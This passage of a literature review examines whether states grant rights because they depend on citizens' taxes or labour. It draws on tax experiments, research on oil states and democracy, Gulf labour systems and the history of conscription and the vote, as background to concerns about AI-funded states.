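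ICTD, a research centre on taxation in poorer countries, called the evidence that taxation increases participation "considerable" when Weigel's article appeared. Most of the studies support that conclusion. But much of the evidence comes from games and surveys, and Kananga is the only case here in which a real government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods.

### Brazilian classrooms

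Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, compared two sources of money for Brazilian municipalities, which run most primary schools, to find out whether taxes improve what governments deliver. From 1998 Brazil's national development bank lent municipalities money at subsidised rates to modernise their tax offices. Municipalities that joined the programme updated their taxpayer registers and became better at recovering arrears. They chose whether to apply, and 339 started the programme between 1999 and 2009. The wait after applying ranged from a couple of months to four years, mainly because the banks handling the applications worked at different speeds.

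Gadenne used the delay between application and the start of the programme to help separate the programme's effect from the ambition of the mayors who applied. If ambitious mayors were the cause, taxes and schools should have started to improve when the mayors applied. She found no change until the programme began.

The programme raised local taxes by 10 or 11 reais per person each year, or about 10 per cent. With that money, municipalities increased the number of classrooms in use by 4 to 5 per cent, and an index of school equipment and facilities improved slightly. Municipalities opened between 0.32 and 0.45 extra classrooms per thousand school-age children. Gadenne calculates that they would have opened about 0.22 if they had spent the new money in their usual proportions.

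Gadenne compared the increase in taxes with increases in a federal grant that depends on population. When a municipality grows past one of 14 thresholds, its grant jumps, although little else changes. The average jump was 12 to 14 reais per person, slightly more than the increase in taxes, and mayors were just as free to decide how to spend it. Gadenne found no effect of the larger grants on the number of classrooms or the quality of schools.

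She found no significant effect of either taxes or grants on the number of municipal health units. Literacy among children aged five to nine rose by about one percentage point where the tax programme operated, but the result disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

The municipalities that joined the tax programme were larger and richer than most of those near a population threshold, and might have spent money better whatever its source. Gadenne still found no effect of grants on schools when she looked only at municipalities that joined the programme and also received the grant, but this group was small. Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison found that the same grant raised schooling and literacy in the 1980s, which is a bigger problem for the idea that governments waste windfalls. Gadenne points out that the grant increases they studied were much larger, at 2.5 per cent of local output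 in rural areas compared with less than 0.3 per cent in her period, and that literacy had more room to improve in the 1980s.

Her data can't show whether taxpayers demanded the classrooms. She had no measure of their efforts to monitor politicians, and turnout was little help because voting is compulsory in Brazil. The programme had no effect on whether voters re-elected the mayor. However, taxes and grants had more similar effects in municipalities with a local radio station. This fits Paler's result, because people notice a tax when they pay it but may need a journalist to tell them about a grant. Another possible explanation for the classrooms is that the programme brought better-off people into the tax system and mayors built what those people wanted.

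Newer studies have focused on how governments raise money. Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel (2024), in *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, randomised the rates that households faced in Kananga's 2018 campaign and found that weak enforcement limits how high the government can usefully set them. In Brazil, Ferraz, Foremny and Santini (2024), in *Losing to Gain*, study how municipal tax collection responds to shocks in transfers. *Administrative Modernization and Municipal Tax Capacity*, by dos Reis, Faria and Betarelli Junior, estimates how the programme that Gadenne used affected tax revenue in the north-east between 1994 and 2023. No one seems to have published a replication of Weigel's participation test in another city.

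### From neighbourhoods to regimes

Weigel did not study how the government responded to the demands in Kananga. The province plans roads and other services for areas larger than a neighbourhood, and its budgets take years to change. Comparing taxed and untaxed neighbourhoods would also miss any response that reached the whole city. If the governor had published the province's accounts because taxpayers asked for them, or sent more police to break up meetings everywhere, the effects would have reached both kinds of neighbourhood.

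The trials also start with people who pay little or no direct tax and then add one. In a country that stopped needing its citizens' taxes, taxes would fall instead, and voters, parties and newspapers would already be used to making demands. Paler's windfall group gives some indication of how people might react, but hearing a few facts about a district budget is different from living through decades of falling taxes.

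A government can also choose which taxes to levy. Weigel suggests that rulers who expect a property tax to make people demand more may prefer less visible taxes on trade and consumption, like England's excise on beer. In laboratory games in Uganda, players were less willing to punish leaders when the tax was less visible. A state can therefore depend heavily on its citizens' taxes and still avoid much of the pressure seen in the experiments.

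Martin (2023), in *Understanding Taxation in Uganda*, argues that the growth of democracy after elections returned in the 1990s led the government to abolish several important taxes, while some others came to look more like a bargain between the government and taxpayers. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that direct taxes on poor Ugandans fell even as total tax revenue rose, and that politicians often timed the cuts to win support. Ugandans paid less direct tax because they had gained political influence, whereas the experiments test whether being taxed leads people to demand more.

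## Oil states that do not need their citizens' taxes or work

The experiments tested what happens when a government starts taxing people. Oil exporters show how politics works when a government hardly needs to tax its citizens, and a few of these governments hardly need their citizens to work either. Those few are the closest historical match for the state that writers on AI worry about, although they still need people to enforce the law and defend the oil.

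### What makes a state a rentier

Economists in the early twentieth century used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to non-European governments. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. He used it for a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments", according to the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001).

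The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). He argued that in a rentier economy, rents predominate and come from abroad. Few people help produce this income, and the rest distribute or spend it. In a rentier state, the government is also the main recipient of the rents.

A rentier state's rent must come from abroad. Rent from inside a country depends on a productive economy, just as a landlord's rent depends on tenants who grow crops, but a government that sells oil to foreigners can do without one. A country that lives on tourism doesn't qualify if most of its people work to earn that money, even though it comes from foreign visitors. The wages that migrants send home don't count either, because they go to families instead of the government. Income from AI would have to meet the same conditions. The Arab oil states of the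 1980s met them easily. Beblawi put oil at more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue, while the industry employed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of their workers.

Giacomo Luciani distinguished productive states, which are funded by the domestic economy, from allocative states, which distribute income from abroad. Beblawi thought that people who pay virtually no tax are "far less demanding in terms of political participation", and Paler's windfall experiment in Java partly supports this view.

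Rentier theory and the dependence claim both predict that people in these oil states will have few political rights, but they differ on public services. Drago and Laine expect a state that earns nothing from its people to stop investing in them, whereas Beblawi describes states that keep their people loyal by spending freely on them.

### Comparing countries

Before Ross's article, most of the evidence came from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian whether it had oil or not. Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. In simplified form, his main result is

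*D* = 0.25 × *D*₅ − 0.035 × *Oil* + 0.92 × ln(*Income*) + other terms,

where *D* is a country's score, *D*₅ is its score five years earlier, *Oil* is fuel exports as a percentage of national income, and *Income* is income per head. Oil and income also date from five years earlier. The other terms include mineral exports, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

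Ross imagines a country of twenty million people with an income of $1,720 each, the average in his data. It discovers an oil field that brings in $10 billion a year. Oil exports rise from nothing to 22.5 per cent of national income, which lowers its democracy score by 0.78 points. But income per head rises by 29 per cent, which raises the score by 0.24, so the country loses 0.54 points overall. The overall loss would be 0.93 points if income had started at $800 a head, and 0.16 if it had started at $8,000. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points from its oil exports alone.

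Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the dependence claim, because farming employs many people and its profits usually go to private owners. When Ross controlled for the share of revenue that governments raised from personal and corporate taxes, including taxes on goods, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent, which is a rough measure of how much of the harm low taxes explain. Ross thought oil could also hold back democracy by paying for patronage and security forces, or by making a country rich without the schooling and skilled work that usually come with wealth.

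Some specialists doubted the tax explanation altogether. John Waterbury argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, without leading people to demand democracy. Laurie Brand's study of Jordan supports the tax explanation, finding that pressure for political representation grew when foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s.

Ross himself reported two weaknesses in the result. The estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent, though it remained statistically significant, when he controlled for other things the Arabian Peninsula's states have in common. The effect was no longer significant when he used fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time. His finding therefore rested largely on comparisons between countries, which differ in many ways besides oil.

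### Comparing countries with their own past

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in 2011, using data from 1800 to 2006. They followed 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals and compared each one's resource income with its democracy score. The two moved in opposite directions in eight countries, rose together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. In a fixed-effects analysis of 163 countries, they found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and the estimated effect was slightly positive.

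Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They objected that looking at oil states alone can't show what oil did to them. These states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, so oil may have held the oil states back.

They also argued that the effect of oil had changed. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, so more than half of the period contained no evidence about its effect. For decades afterwards, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rents. During the 1960s and 1970s, governments renegotiated contracts or nationalised the industry. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, nationalisation raised the government's share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Many governments of oil-producing countries then met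 Beblawi's conditions for the first time.

The table shows a country's chance of becoming democratic in an average year. Major producers are countries with oil income above $500 per person.

| Period | Major oil producers | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.90% | 1.66% |
| 1981–2002 | 0.74% | 3.51% |

At the later rates, a country without much oil would have a 54 per cent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, while a major producer would have a 15 per cent chance. The difference also appears when Andersen and Ross use Haber and Menaldo's fixed effects and allow the effect of oil to change around 1980.

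Andersen and Ross calculate that oil still accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in oil producers' democracy scores after 1984, or 4.5 per cent if it affects only autocracies. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change, because the data on nationalisation are poor. Oil prices also soared in the same decade, and the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s reached Latin America and eastern Europe long before it had much effect on the Gulf.

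Brooks and Kurtz (2016), in *Oil and Democracy*, argue that many of these comparisons wrongly treat oil income as a product of geology alone. Oil output also depends on industry and investment, and industrialisation affects whether a country becomes democratic, so the comparisons may attribute effects of industrialisation to oil. Using worldwide data from 1970 to 2006, Brooks and Kurtz find that this problem and the influence of neighbouring regimes both matter a great deal. They conclude that oil isn't necessarily a curse and may even help democracy.

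Kevin Tsui tried to get around the problem by studying when oil was discovered and how much was found, instead of how much a country later pumped. A government can encourage exploration, but it can't decide how much oil is underground. He found that larger discoveries left countries less democratic. Kristopher Ramsay used natural disasters that affected the world oil price. A storm that damages wells in one country raises the income of producers elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their own policies. He also found that oil income made countries less democratic, in a period mostly during or after the nationalisations.

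The results also conflict partly because of missing data. Secretive governments publish fewer figures, and most statistical programs drop any country-year with a missing value. Lall used multiple imputation, which fills the gaps with several sets of plausible values and combines the results from each. His results support Andersen and Ross's view that a curse appeared with the nationalisations.

Ross later reviewed the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and, according to Climate Diplomacy's summary, concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 meta-analysis of many studies found that oil was linked to less democracy on average, though the link varied between regions. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil has hindered democracy in autocracies since about 1980. It is much less clear how much of this effect comes from governments no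 longer needing taxes, since oil money also pays for patronage and police.

### When oil reaches a democracy

Oil could lower average democracy scores by destroying democracies or by helping dictators survive, and the average alone doesn't distinguish between the two. A forecast about AI in countries that already have elections depends heavily on which of these happens.

Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, separated them using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They classed each country as either democratic or autocratic in each year, then estimated how oil affected its chance of being democratic in the next. Leaving out their other variables, the model is

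log-odds of democracy = *a* + *b* × *Oil* + *c* × *Dem* + *d* × *Oil* × *Dem*,

where *Dem* is 1 if the country was democratic the year before and 0 if it wasn't. In an autocracy the last two terms disappear, so the effect of oil is *b*. In a democracy it is *b* + *d*. Wiens and colleagues found that greater dependence on oil made autocracies less likely to become democratic, and that these yearly effects accumulated into a large one over time. It had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

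Their explanation is that a ruler who receives oil money before he has to bargain with taxpayers may never need to give them a say. If people can already vote out the government and inspect its accounts when the money arrives, they can use those powers to influence how it is spent. Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, also found no effect on democracies. In autocracies, windfalls made moderately entrenched regimes more autocratic but left the most entrenched ones almost unchanged.

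The evidence includes few democracies that relied extremely heavily on oil. Venezuela was the only long-established democracy among the fifteen states most reliant on oil in Ross's ranking, which mostly used figures for 1995. The other democracies whose survival Wiens and colleagues discuss, such as Britain and Canada, also had large economies outside oil to tax. We know that democracies can usually survive with some oil revenue, but we know much less about what happens when oil funds almost all government spending.

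Norway is an imperfect counterexample because its state still depended on its people, partly by choice. It ranked sixteenth on Ross's list, with fuel exports worth 13 per cent of national income, slightly above Iran's figure for 1983. Norwegian men and women could all vote by 1913, more than half a century before the country found its large offshore fields, and oil never threatened its democracy. But the government kept taxing wages and consumption heavily, put much of the oil income into a fund invested abroad, and limited how much of it ministers could spend each year. Most Norwegians also continued to work outside the oil industry. The case shows that voters can keep control of a huge windfall, but it is weak evidence about a state with no other income.

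Venezuela depended heavily on oil. It held competitive elections from 1958 and stayed democratic in the 1960s and 1970s, while the armed forces seized power in much of South America. Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) argues that oil helped keep it democratic. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which draws on his work, Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

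Dunning's reasoning fits the earlier formula in which an elite accepts democracy when its expected loss *R* is less than the cost of repression *C*. Suppose that the poor majority would vote for spending of *G*, and that the elite would have to pay for it through taxes. Oil income of *N* can cover part of the bill. However, by holding on to power the elite could have kept a share *k* of the oil for itself, and it loses this too. In a simple version of the argument,

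*R* = (*G* − *N*) + *kN* when *N* is less than *G*,

*R* = *kN* when *N* is greater than *G*.

In an invented example, democracy takes 100 in taxes from the elite of a country without oil (*G* = 100), and half of the elite's oil income in a country with oil (*k* = 0.5). If oil brings in 80, the elite pays 20 in taxes and gives up 40 of oil income, for a total loss of 60. If oil brings in 300, it pays no tax but gives up 150. If repression costs 80, the elite accepts democracy only in the country where oil brings in 80. This could explain why oil seems to have helped democracy in Latin America, where inequality made *G* large and the rich had other wealth to protect, but hindered it around the Gulf.

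Venezuelan democracy eventually failed. Dunning links its troubles to the fall in oil income during the 1980s and 1990s, which sharpened the conflict over who should pay for public spending. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, later took firm control of the state oil company. When prices rose, he spent its income outside the ordinary budget while weakening the courts and the opposition. Oil had once made democracy cheaper for the rich, but it now made it easier for a president to govern without their cooperation. Venezuela supports Dunning's account of how democracy survived for forty years, but it also casts doubt on the idea that elected institutions protect a country from the political dangers of oil.

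### Citizens who receive more than they pay

The Gulf monarchies come closest to needing neither taxes nor work from their citizens, because they have oil revenue and import most of their labour. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and about three in ten in Kuwait. Saudi Arabia's 2022 census counted 18.8 million citizens in a population of 32.2 million. Foreigners hold well over nine in ten private-sector jobs in Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, and roughly four in five in Saudi Arabia.

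Gulf citizens receive a great deal from states that don't need their taxes or labour, which suggests that states don't serve people only for those things. Beblawi described free or very cheap schools and health care, often of good quality, and government jobs for nearly every citizen who wanted one. He wrote that many officials saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Governments also let citizens earn money simply by being citizens. Foreign companies had to sell through local agents, and a foreigner who wanted to practise a trade often had to give a citizen a share of the proceeds to act as his sponsor, or *kafil*. During a stock market boom, Kuwait gave each citizen the right to buy shares in new companies, and people who didn't want the shares sold that right.

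In Kuwait this system began as a way of winning support. In the early 1950s the emir, Abdullah al-Salim, had the government buy land from leading families for far more than its market value. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the wider arrangement in Arab states as an "authoritarian bargain", in which people accepted having little political say in return for welfare, jobs and security.

Defenders of the dependence claim could answer that rulers need their citizens' loyalty, and they may be right. But every ruler prefers loyal subjects to rebellious ones, so if loyalty counts as a need, the claim can explain almost any benefit a state provides. Rulers would also not necessarily lose this reason to provide benefits if machines replaced workers and soldiers. It is more useful to treat loyalty as part of the separate explanation that states provide benefits because they fear revolt.

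A state can also give each citizen more when fewer people share the money. An oil income of $50 billion a year comes to about $33,000 each for 1.5 million citizens, but only $2,500 each for 20 million. This is one reason to be careful about using Kuwait or Qatar to predict what larger countries would do for people they no longer needed.

The Gulf provides some evidence that people lose political influence when a ruler stops needing their money. Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar depended on merchants for revenue and had to listen to them. Once they had oil, they no longer had to ask the merchants for money, and Jill Crystal found that oil made both governments less accountable to them. The merchants remained rich, often through government contracts and the exclusive right to sell foreign brands.

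### Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates

Ordinary Kuwaitis gained more political power than citizens of the UAE, although both governments had enormous oil incomes. Kuwait's 1962 constitution created an elected National Assembly that could block laws, question ministers and remove them by a vote of no confidence. The UAE's Federal National Council only advises the government. The country's rulers appoint half of its forty members, and voters selected by the rulers have elected the other half since 2006.

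In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb traces the difference to a threat from Iraq, which claimed all of Kuwait when Kuwait became independent in 1961. The emir had reason to show that his people supported him and that Kuwait was a real state, and an elected assembly helped with both. The rulers of the UAE never faced a comparable claim to their whole country. Kuwait's emir suspended the assembly in 1986, but after Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family promised from exile to restore it, and elections followed in 1992.

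On this account, Kuwaiti citizens gained rights because their ruler needed their political support against Iraq. He didn't need their income tax, and Kuwait was too small to stop the Iraqi army even if it conscripted every man. Herb's comparison shows that a state living almost entirely on oil can give its people real power, but also that it took unusual outside pressure.

He also compares how the two systems affected the economy. In most countries, voters benefit when private companies grow because the companies employ them and pay taxes. In Kuwait, most voters worked for the government, while private companies mainly employed foreigners and paid little tax. Members of parliament therefore had less reason to support business and more reason to demand higher public salaries. The rulers of Dubai, one of the UAE's seven emirates, could build ports, hotels and property developments without having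 to persuade voters, and they made money from many of these projects. Kuwait's parliament responded to citizens, whose interests gave it little reason to build an economy that could survive without oil.

Kuwaitis have since lost much of this power. In May 2024 Emir Mishal al-Ahmad dissolved the National Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Rulers had also suspended the assembly in 1976 and 1986. Since 2024, the government has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, which removes their political rights and their claim to benefits. Kuwait had relied on oil revenue for decades, and the state's need for its people did not obviously change in 2024, so the dependence claim doesn't explain the timing. It may help explain why the emir could act without fearing a tax strike.

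### New taxes and conscripts

Gulf states have recently begun to tax their citizens more, which further tests the dependence claim. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced value added tax, a tax on most purchases, at 5 per cent in 2018. Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15 per cent in 2020, after oil prices collapsed, and still has no elected national parliament. Shoppers can't easily refuse to pay the tax, just as they couldn't with England's excise.

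Oman has gone further by planning the region's first personal income tax. A June 2025 decree sets a 5 per cent tax on income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) a year, starting in January 2028. The government expects about 1 per cent of the population to owe it. If the tax leads people to demand a say in government, the first demands will come from the rich, including well-paid foreigners who can't become voters.

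The UAE and Qatar also introduced compulsory military service for young male citizens in 2014, and Kuwait revived its own system in 2017. Political rights have not expanded since. Qatar held its first elections for most of the seats on its legislative council in 2021 but abolished them after a referendum in November 2024. A decade may be too short to judge. Conscription may also be a poor measure of how badly these governments need the men, because their armies recruit foreigners too and the governments have presented service partly as a way of teaching discipline and national loyalty.

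Some observers think these states have already changed fundamentally. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla calls the Gulf economies "post-oil and post-rentier", according to Belfer Center (2026). The Belfer Center itself thinks a productive economy is still a long way off for the region, but warns against underestimating its ability to survive without one.

### Workers the Gulf cannot do without

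The Gulf states depend most on the labour of migrant workers, who build the cities, staff the shops and hospitals, and care for citizens' children and elderly parents. These workers can't vote, they almost never become citizens, and many can't legally form a union or strike. Bahrain also recruits many of its police abroad.

The traditional rules of *kafala*, the sponsorship system, made it hard for migrant workers to withhold their labour. A worker usually needs an employer to sponsor his residence permit. Under the traditional rules, he could not change jobs without that employer's permission, and in some countries he also needed it to leave the country. If he quit, he could lose his right to stay. Many workers had also borrowed to pay recruitment agents, so going home early could leave them with a debt and no wages.

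The Gulf states need migrants as a group much more than they need any one of them. Building in Qatar would stop if all the construction workers left, but an employer who loses one can hire another from Nepal, Bangladesh or India at little cost. Workers would have to act together to gain bargaining power, and the ban on strikes and the threat of deportation make this dangerous. A citizen with an undemanding government job could stop work with little effect on the economy, but the government can't deport him as easily and has more to fear from his anger.

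Some countries have improved their rules for migrant workers. In 2020 Qatar let most workers change jobs without their employer's consent and stopped requiring exit permits for nearly all of those who still needed them. A minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, followed in 2021. Qatar had needed these workers for decades without making such changes. It acted after it was chosen to host the 2022 football World Cup and after unions, journalists and the International Labour Organization had spent years publicising abuses. Outside pressure explains the timing better than a sudden increase in the need for labour does.

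The comparison between citizens and migrants is therefore strong evidence against the view that states treat people better because they need their work. These states import the labour they need on terms they set, and they reserve most benefits for citizens, whose labour matters much less. But differences among the migrants fit that view better. Since 2019 the UAE has offered renewable residence permits of up to ten years to investors, scientists and other specialists, who don't need an employer to sponsor them but still cannot vote. Like the merchant in Bates and Lien's argument, these people can take their money or skills elsewhere, and the government would find them hard to replace.

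## Mass armies and the right to vote

For centuries, rulers could replace soldiers much as an employer in the Gulf can replace migrant workers. About half the men in the army of the early Dutch Republic were foreigners, as were more than four-fifths of those under Swedish command in several battles of the Thirty Years War. A ruler who could hire men abroad had little reason to offer his own subjects anything in return for fighting. By 1914 the European powers wanted armies of millions and had to find most of the men at home. If the dependence claim is right, those men should have gained rights.

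Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) trace this idea, which predates mass armies, to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that republics would give more people the vote in return for citizens' military service.

### Why armies grew

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) presents figures on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table shows averages for the years when these countries were at war.

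| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues found no jump in the size of armies, or in the share of people serving, after 1789, although many scholars date the mass army to the French Revolution. In 1793 the revolutionary government declared that anyone could be required to defend the nation, but the decree was a brief emergency measure, and Napoleon went back to a system in which a rich man could pay someone to take his place.

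Before railways, armies ate whatever they found on the way to battle, so a very large army would soon have starved. Railways removed this limit. France first used them on a large scale in war in 1859, and from then on the wartime forces of the great powers were about two million men larger on average, while the share of the population serving rose by 2.1 percentage points. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and accounting for track removed most of the jump in army size after 1859. States that wanted large armies might have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect, but the paper cites evidence that governments expecting war usually took control of existing lines instead.

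Hiring armies of this size at market wages would have been ruinously expensive, so the great powers turned to universal conscription, which the paper defines as conscription with no exemptions for property owners and no right to buy a substitute. Prussia introduced it in 1813, before it had railways, but Austria followed only in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916. The need for mass armies lasted about a century, since forces shrank again after 1970.

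The figures also support the reverse explanation, that giving people a say in government makes it easier to recruit them. When at war, democracies had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in the military than other great powers did, after adjusting for income, literacy and railways.

### Why pay soldiers in votes?

The Polish-British sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned the link between fighting and equality into a general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He thought that all power rests in the end on force. Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog's summary of the book, quotes his view that military organisation shapes a society mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence". His best-known measure is the military participation ratio:

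*MPR* = people the state uses for war / total population.

Andreski expected society to be more equal when the ratio of soldiers to population is high, as it is when most men bear arms. If a few knights do all the fighting, they can keep everybody else down. In the First World War, Britain mobilised 13 per cent of its population, and Germany and France roughly 20 per cent each.

The ratio does not measure who controls the weapons. In ancient Athens, a citizen who fought as a heavy infantryman owned his spear and shield, while a conscript of 1914 received a rifle from the state, used it under an officer's orders and handed it back when he left. Andreski allowed for this by also considering how easily a ruler could suppress the population.

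Even a ruler who has to reward soldiers could offer them land or pensions and keep political power for himself. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, use the commitment problem to explain why he might offer the vote instead. In their model a rich elite governs, the poor serve in the army, and the country loses any war in which they don't fight hard. Officers catch a shirker with probability *q*, and the state then denies him all future benefits, which are worth *B* to him. If fighting hard costs him *e*, he will do it only when

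*q* × *B* ≥ *e*.

With an even chance of getting caught and a cost of 50, the state has to promise benefits worth at least 100.

Soldiers must also believe that the elite will keep its promise of benefits after the war. Once the war is over, the elite would like to stop paying, but the risk that the poor won't fight in the next war deters it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing that war would cost the elite 1,000. Just after one war, there may be a 30 per cent chance of another soon, so breaking the promise costs the elite 300 on average. After a long peace, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the cost to 50. If continuing the benefits would cost the elite 200, it will pay at first and stop later. Soldiers can foresee this, so the promise doesn't motivate them. Giving them the vote may also cost the elite 200, but the elite only has to keep the promise of the vote once, just after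 the war, when breaking it would cost 300. From then on, the poor are the majority and vote for the benefits themselves.

In the model, the elite grants the vote only when the threat is moderate and fighting demands so much of soldiers that they need a large reward. If defeat would do the elite little harm, it offers nothing. If defeat would be catastrophic, the elite can keep power by promising benefits instead, because people know it can never safely break that promise. The claim that dependence is sufficient therefore fails for political rights in this model, since a ruler who desperately needs soldiers may get them to fight in return for services alone.

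Ticchi and Vindigni assume that the elite can't change the political system during a war, and that it can never take the vote back. Several of the cases below contradict one assumption or the other.

### Two centuries of conscription and voting

The most direct test is *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018), which combines data on conscription, wars and voting rights from 1817 to about 2000. It excludes countries once all men can vote, because conscription can't lead to a right that men already have. This leaves 1,371 country-years, each covering one country in one year. In 47 of them, about 3 per cent, the country extended the vote to men of a lower social class, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985.

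Overall, countries with conscription were no more likely to extend the vote to more men than countries without it. Ingesson and colleagues found a difference only when they separated peacetime from wartime. The table gives the predicted chance of such an extension in a single year.

| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If these chances stayed the same every year, a country with conscripts would have a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, against 9 per cent in four years of peace. The pattern also held in comparisons of each country with its own past, and in countries that had introduced conscription within the previous five years.

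They considered two explanations. The first is a bargain in which men accept conscription as legitimate only if they get the vote, so the reward should be greatest when service is most dangerous. This treats conscription as a tax paid in labour, and it resembles the argument about kings and parliaments. The second is that conscription gathers and arms men who could overthrow the government. Soldiers at the front can't easily do that, so governments should fear them most when a war ends. Frightened governments should also make wider reforms, such as holding elections for the first time or giving up royal control of ministers.

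The results fit the bargain better. In 6,317 country-years of authoritarian rule, conscription had no visible link with transitions to democracy during wars or just after them. It also had no link with extending the vote to women alone, and the states in the data conscripted few if any women. Conscription did not protect democracies from coups either. Argentina conscripted men for most of the twentieth century, and its armed forces repeatedly overthrew elected governments.

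However, the test can't fully separate the bargain from fear. A frightened government may offer only the vote, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, who led the work on the voting data, concluded that the threat of revolution was the main reason for extensions of the vote. The war measure also lags by a year, so the main result includes extensions made the year after a war, when soldiers were coming home. Ingesson and colleagues reran the analysis without this lag and found much the same effect.

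The small number of cases is a bigger problem. The predicted chances come from the 837 country-years with full data, which include only about 25 extensions of the vote. The country already had conscription in 87 per cent of those country-years. If wars were equally common with and without conscription, only about 15 country-years combined war with no conscription, so a few events could greatly change the predicted chance for that group.

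Ingesson and colleagues also adjusted for the share of government revenue from oil and minerals, which they expected to free rulers from having to bargain with soldiers. This income was associated with fewer transitions to democracy, as in the research on oil states, but not with fewer extensions of the male vote.

### Britain and the Act of 1918

Britain fought the first part of the war with volunteers and introduced conscription in 1916, when about three in five men could vote. The Representation of the People Act, which became law in February 1918 while the fighting continued, gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30.

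Ministers described the change as repaying a debt to those who had served. George Cave, the home secretary, told Parliament that the war had removed the class feeling that had kept so many people from voting. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, later wrote that conscription had made the country see the injustice, because "Millions of men were forced to risk their lives" for a policy they had no part in choosing. The details of the law support these explanations, which matters because politicians often give generous reasons for what they do. Men who had served in the war could vote at 19, and most conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years.

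The war also meant that men who had gone to fight were losing votes they already had, because the electoral register required a year's residence in one place. An all-party conference met in October 1916 to deal with this problem and recommended a much wider franchise.

Britain might have taken this step even without a war. The government had introduced a bill in 1912 to give nearly all men the vote, but withdrew it after a dispute over women's suffrage. Parliament had already widened the male franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscripting anybody. Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016), in *Democracy and International Conflict*, suggest that the threat of war could still explain such extensions. If a proportional tax pays for defence, a man with half the average income pays half as much towards a new warship as the average taxpayer. Poorer voters therefore favour more military spending, and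 an elite that gives them the vote commits the country to an arms budget that may deter its rivals. Benjamin Disraeli, who had steered the 1867 reform through the Commons, said in 1872 that working people were proud of the empire and wanted to maintain it.

On this account, the elite needed poor men as voters rather than as soldiers. But Vesperoni and Wärneryd's modern evidence is weak. They note that NATO's democracies account for about 60 per cent of the world's military spending, but that could be because many of them are rich.

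Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917 shows how hard it is to tell a reward for service from electoral calculation. It gave the vote to everyone serving in the forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. The government was about to fight an election over conscription, which many Canadians opposed but soldiers were likely to support. A companion law took the vote away from most conscientious objectors and from many immigrants born in enemy countries.

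### Senegal's Four Communes

The First World War produced very different results for neighbouring groups of soldiers in French West Africa. Africans born in four coastal towns in Senegal, known as the Four Communes, had been able to vote for a deputy in the French parliament since 1848, but French officials disputed whether they were citizens and kept them out of the regular army. In 1914 these voters elected Blaise Diagne, the first black African to sit in the French parliament.

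Diagne used the war to settle the legal status of the men of the Communes. A law of October 1915 gave France soldiers by letting these men serve in regular French units, with the same obligations as other Frenchmen. A second law, in September 1916, declared that they and their descendants were French citizens, and officials could no longer easily challenge their status.

This is one of the clearest exchanges of service for rights, but the people who made it already had a vote and a representative in Paris. Elsewhere in French West Africa, people were subjects without political rights. France took roughly 170,000 soldiers from the region during the war, many by force, and about 30,000 died. Villages in what are now Mali and Burkina Faso rose against recruitment in 1915 and 1916, and the French army crushed the revolts. In 1918 the government sent Diagne to the region, where he recruited over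 60,000 more men. His promises included an easier path to citizenship for decorated soldiers, but few ever obtained citizenship. In 1919 France extended conscription in the region into peacetime. Most West Africans became citizens only in 1946, after another world war, and did not all have the vote until 1956.

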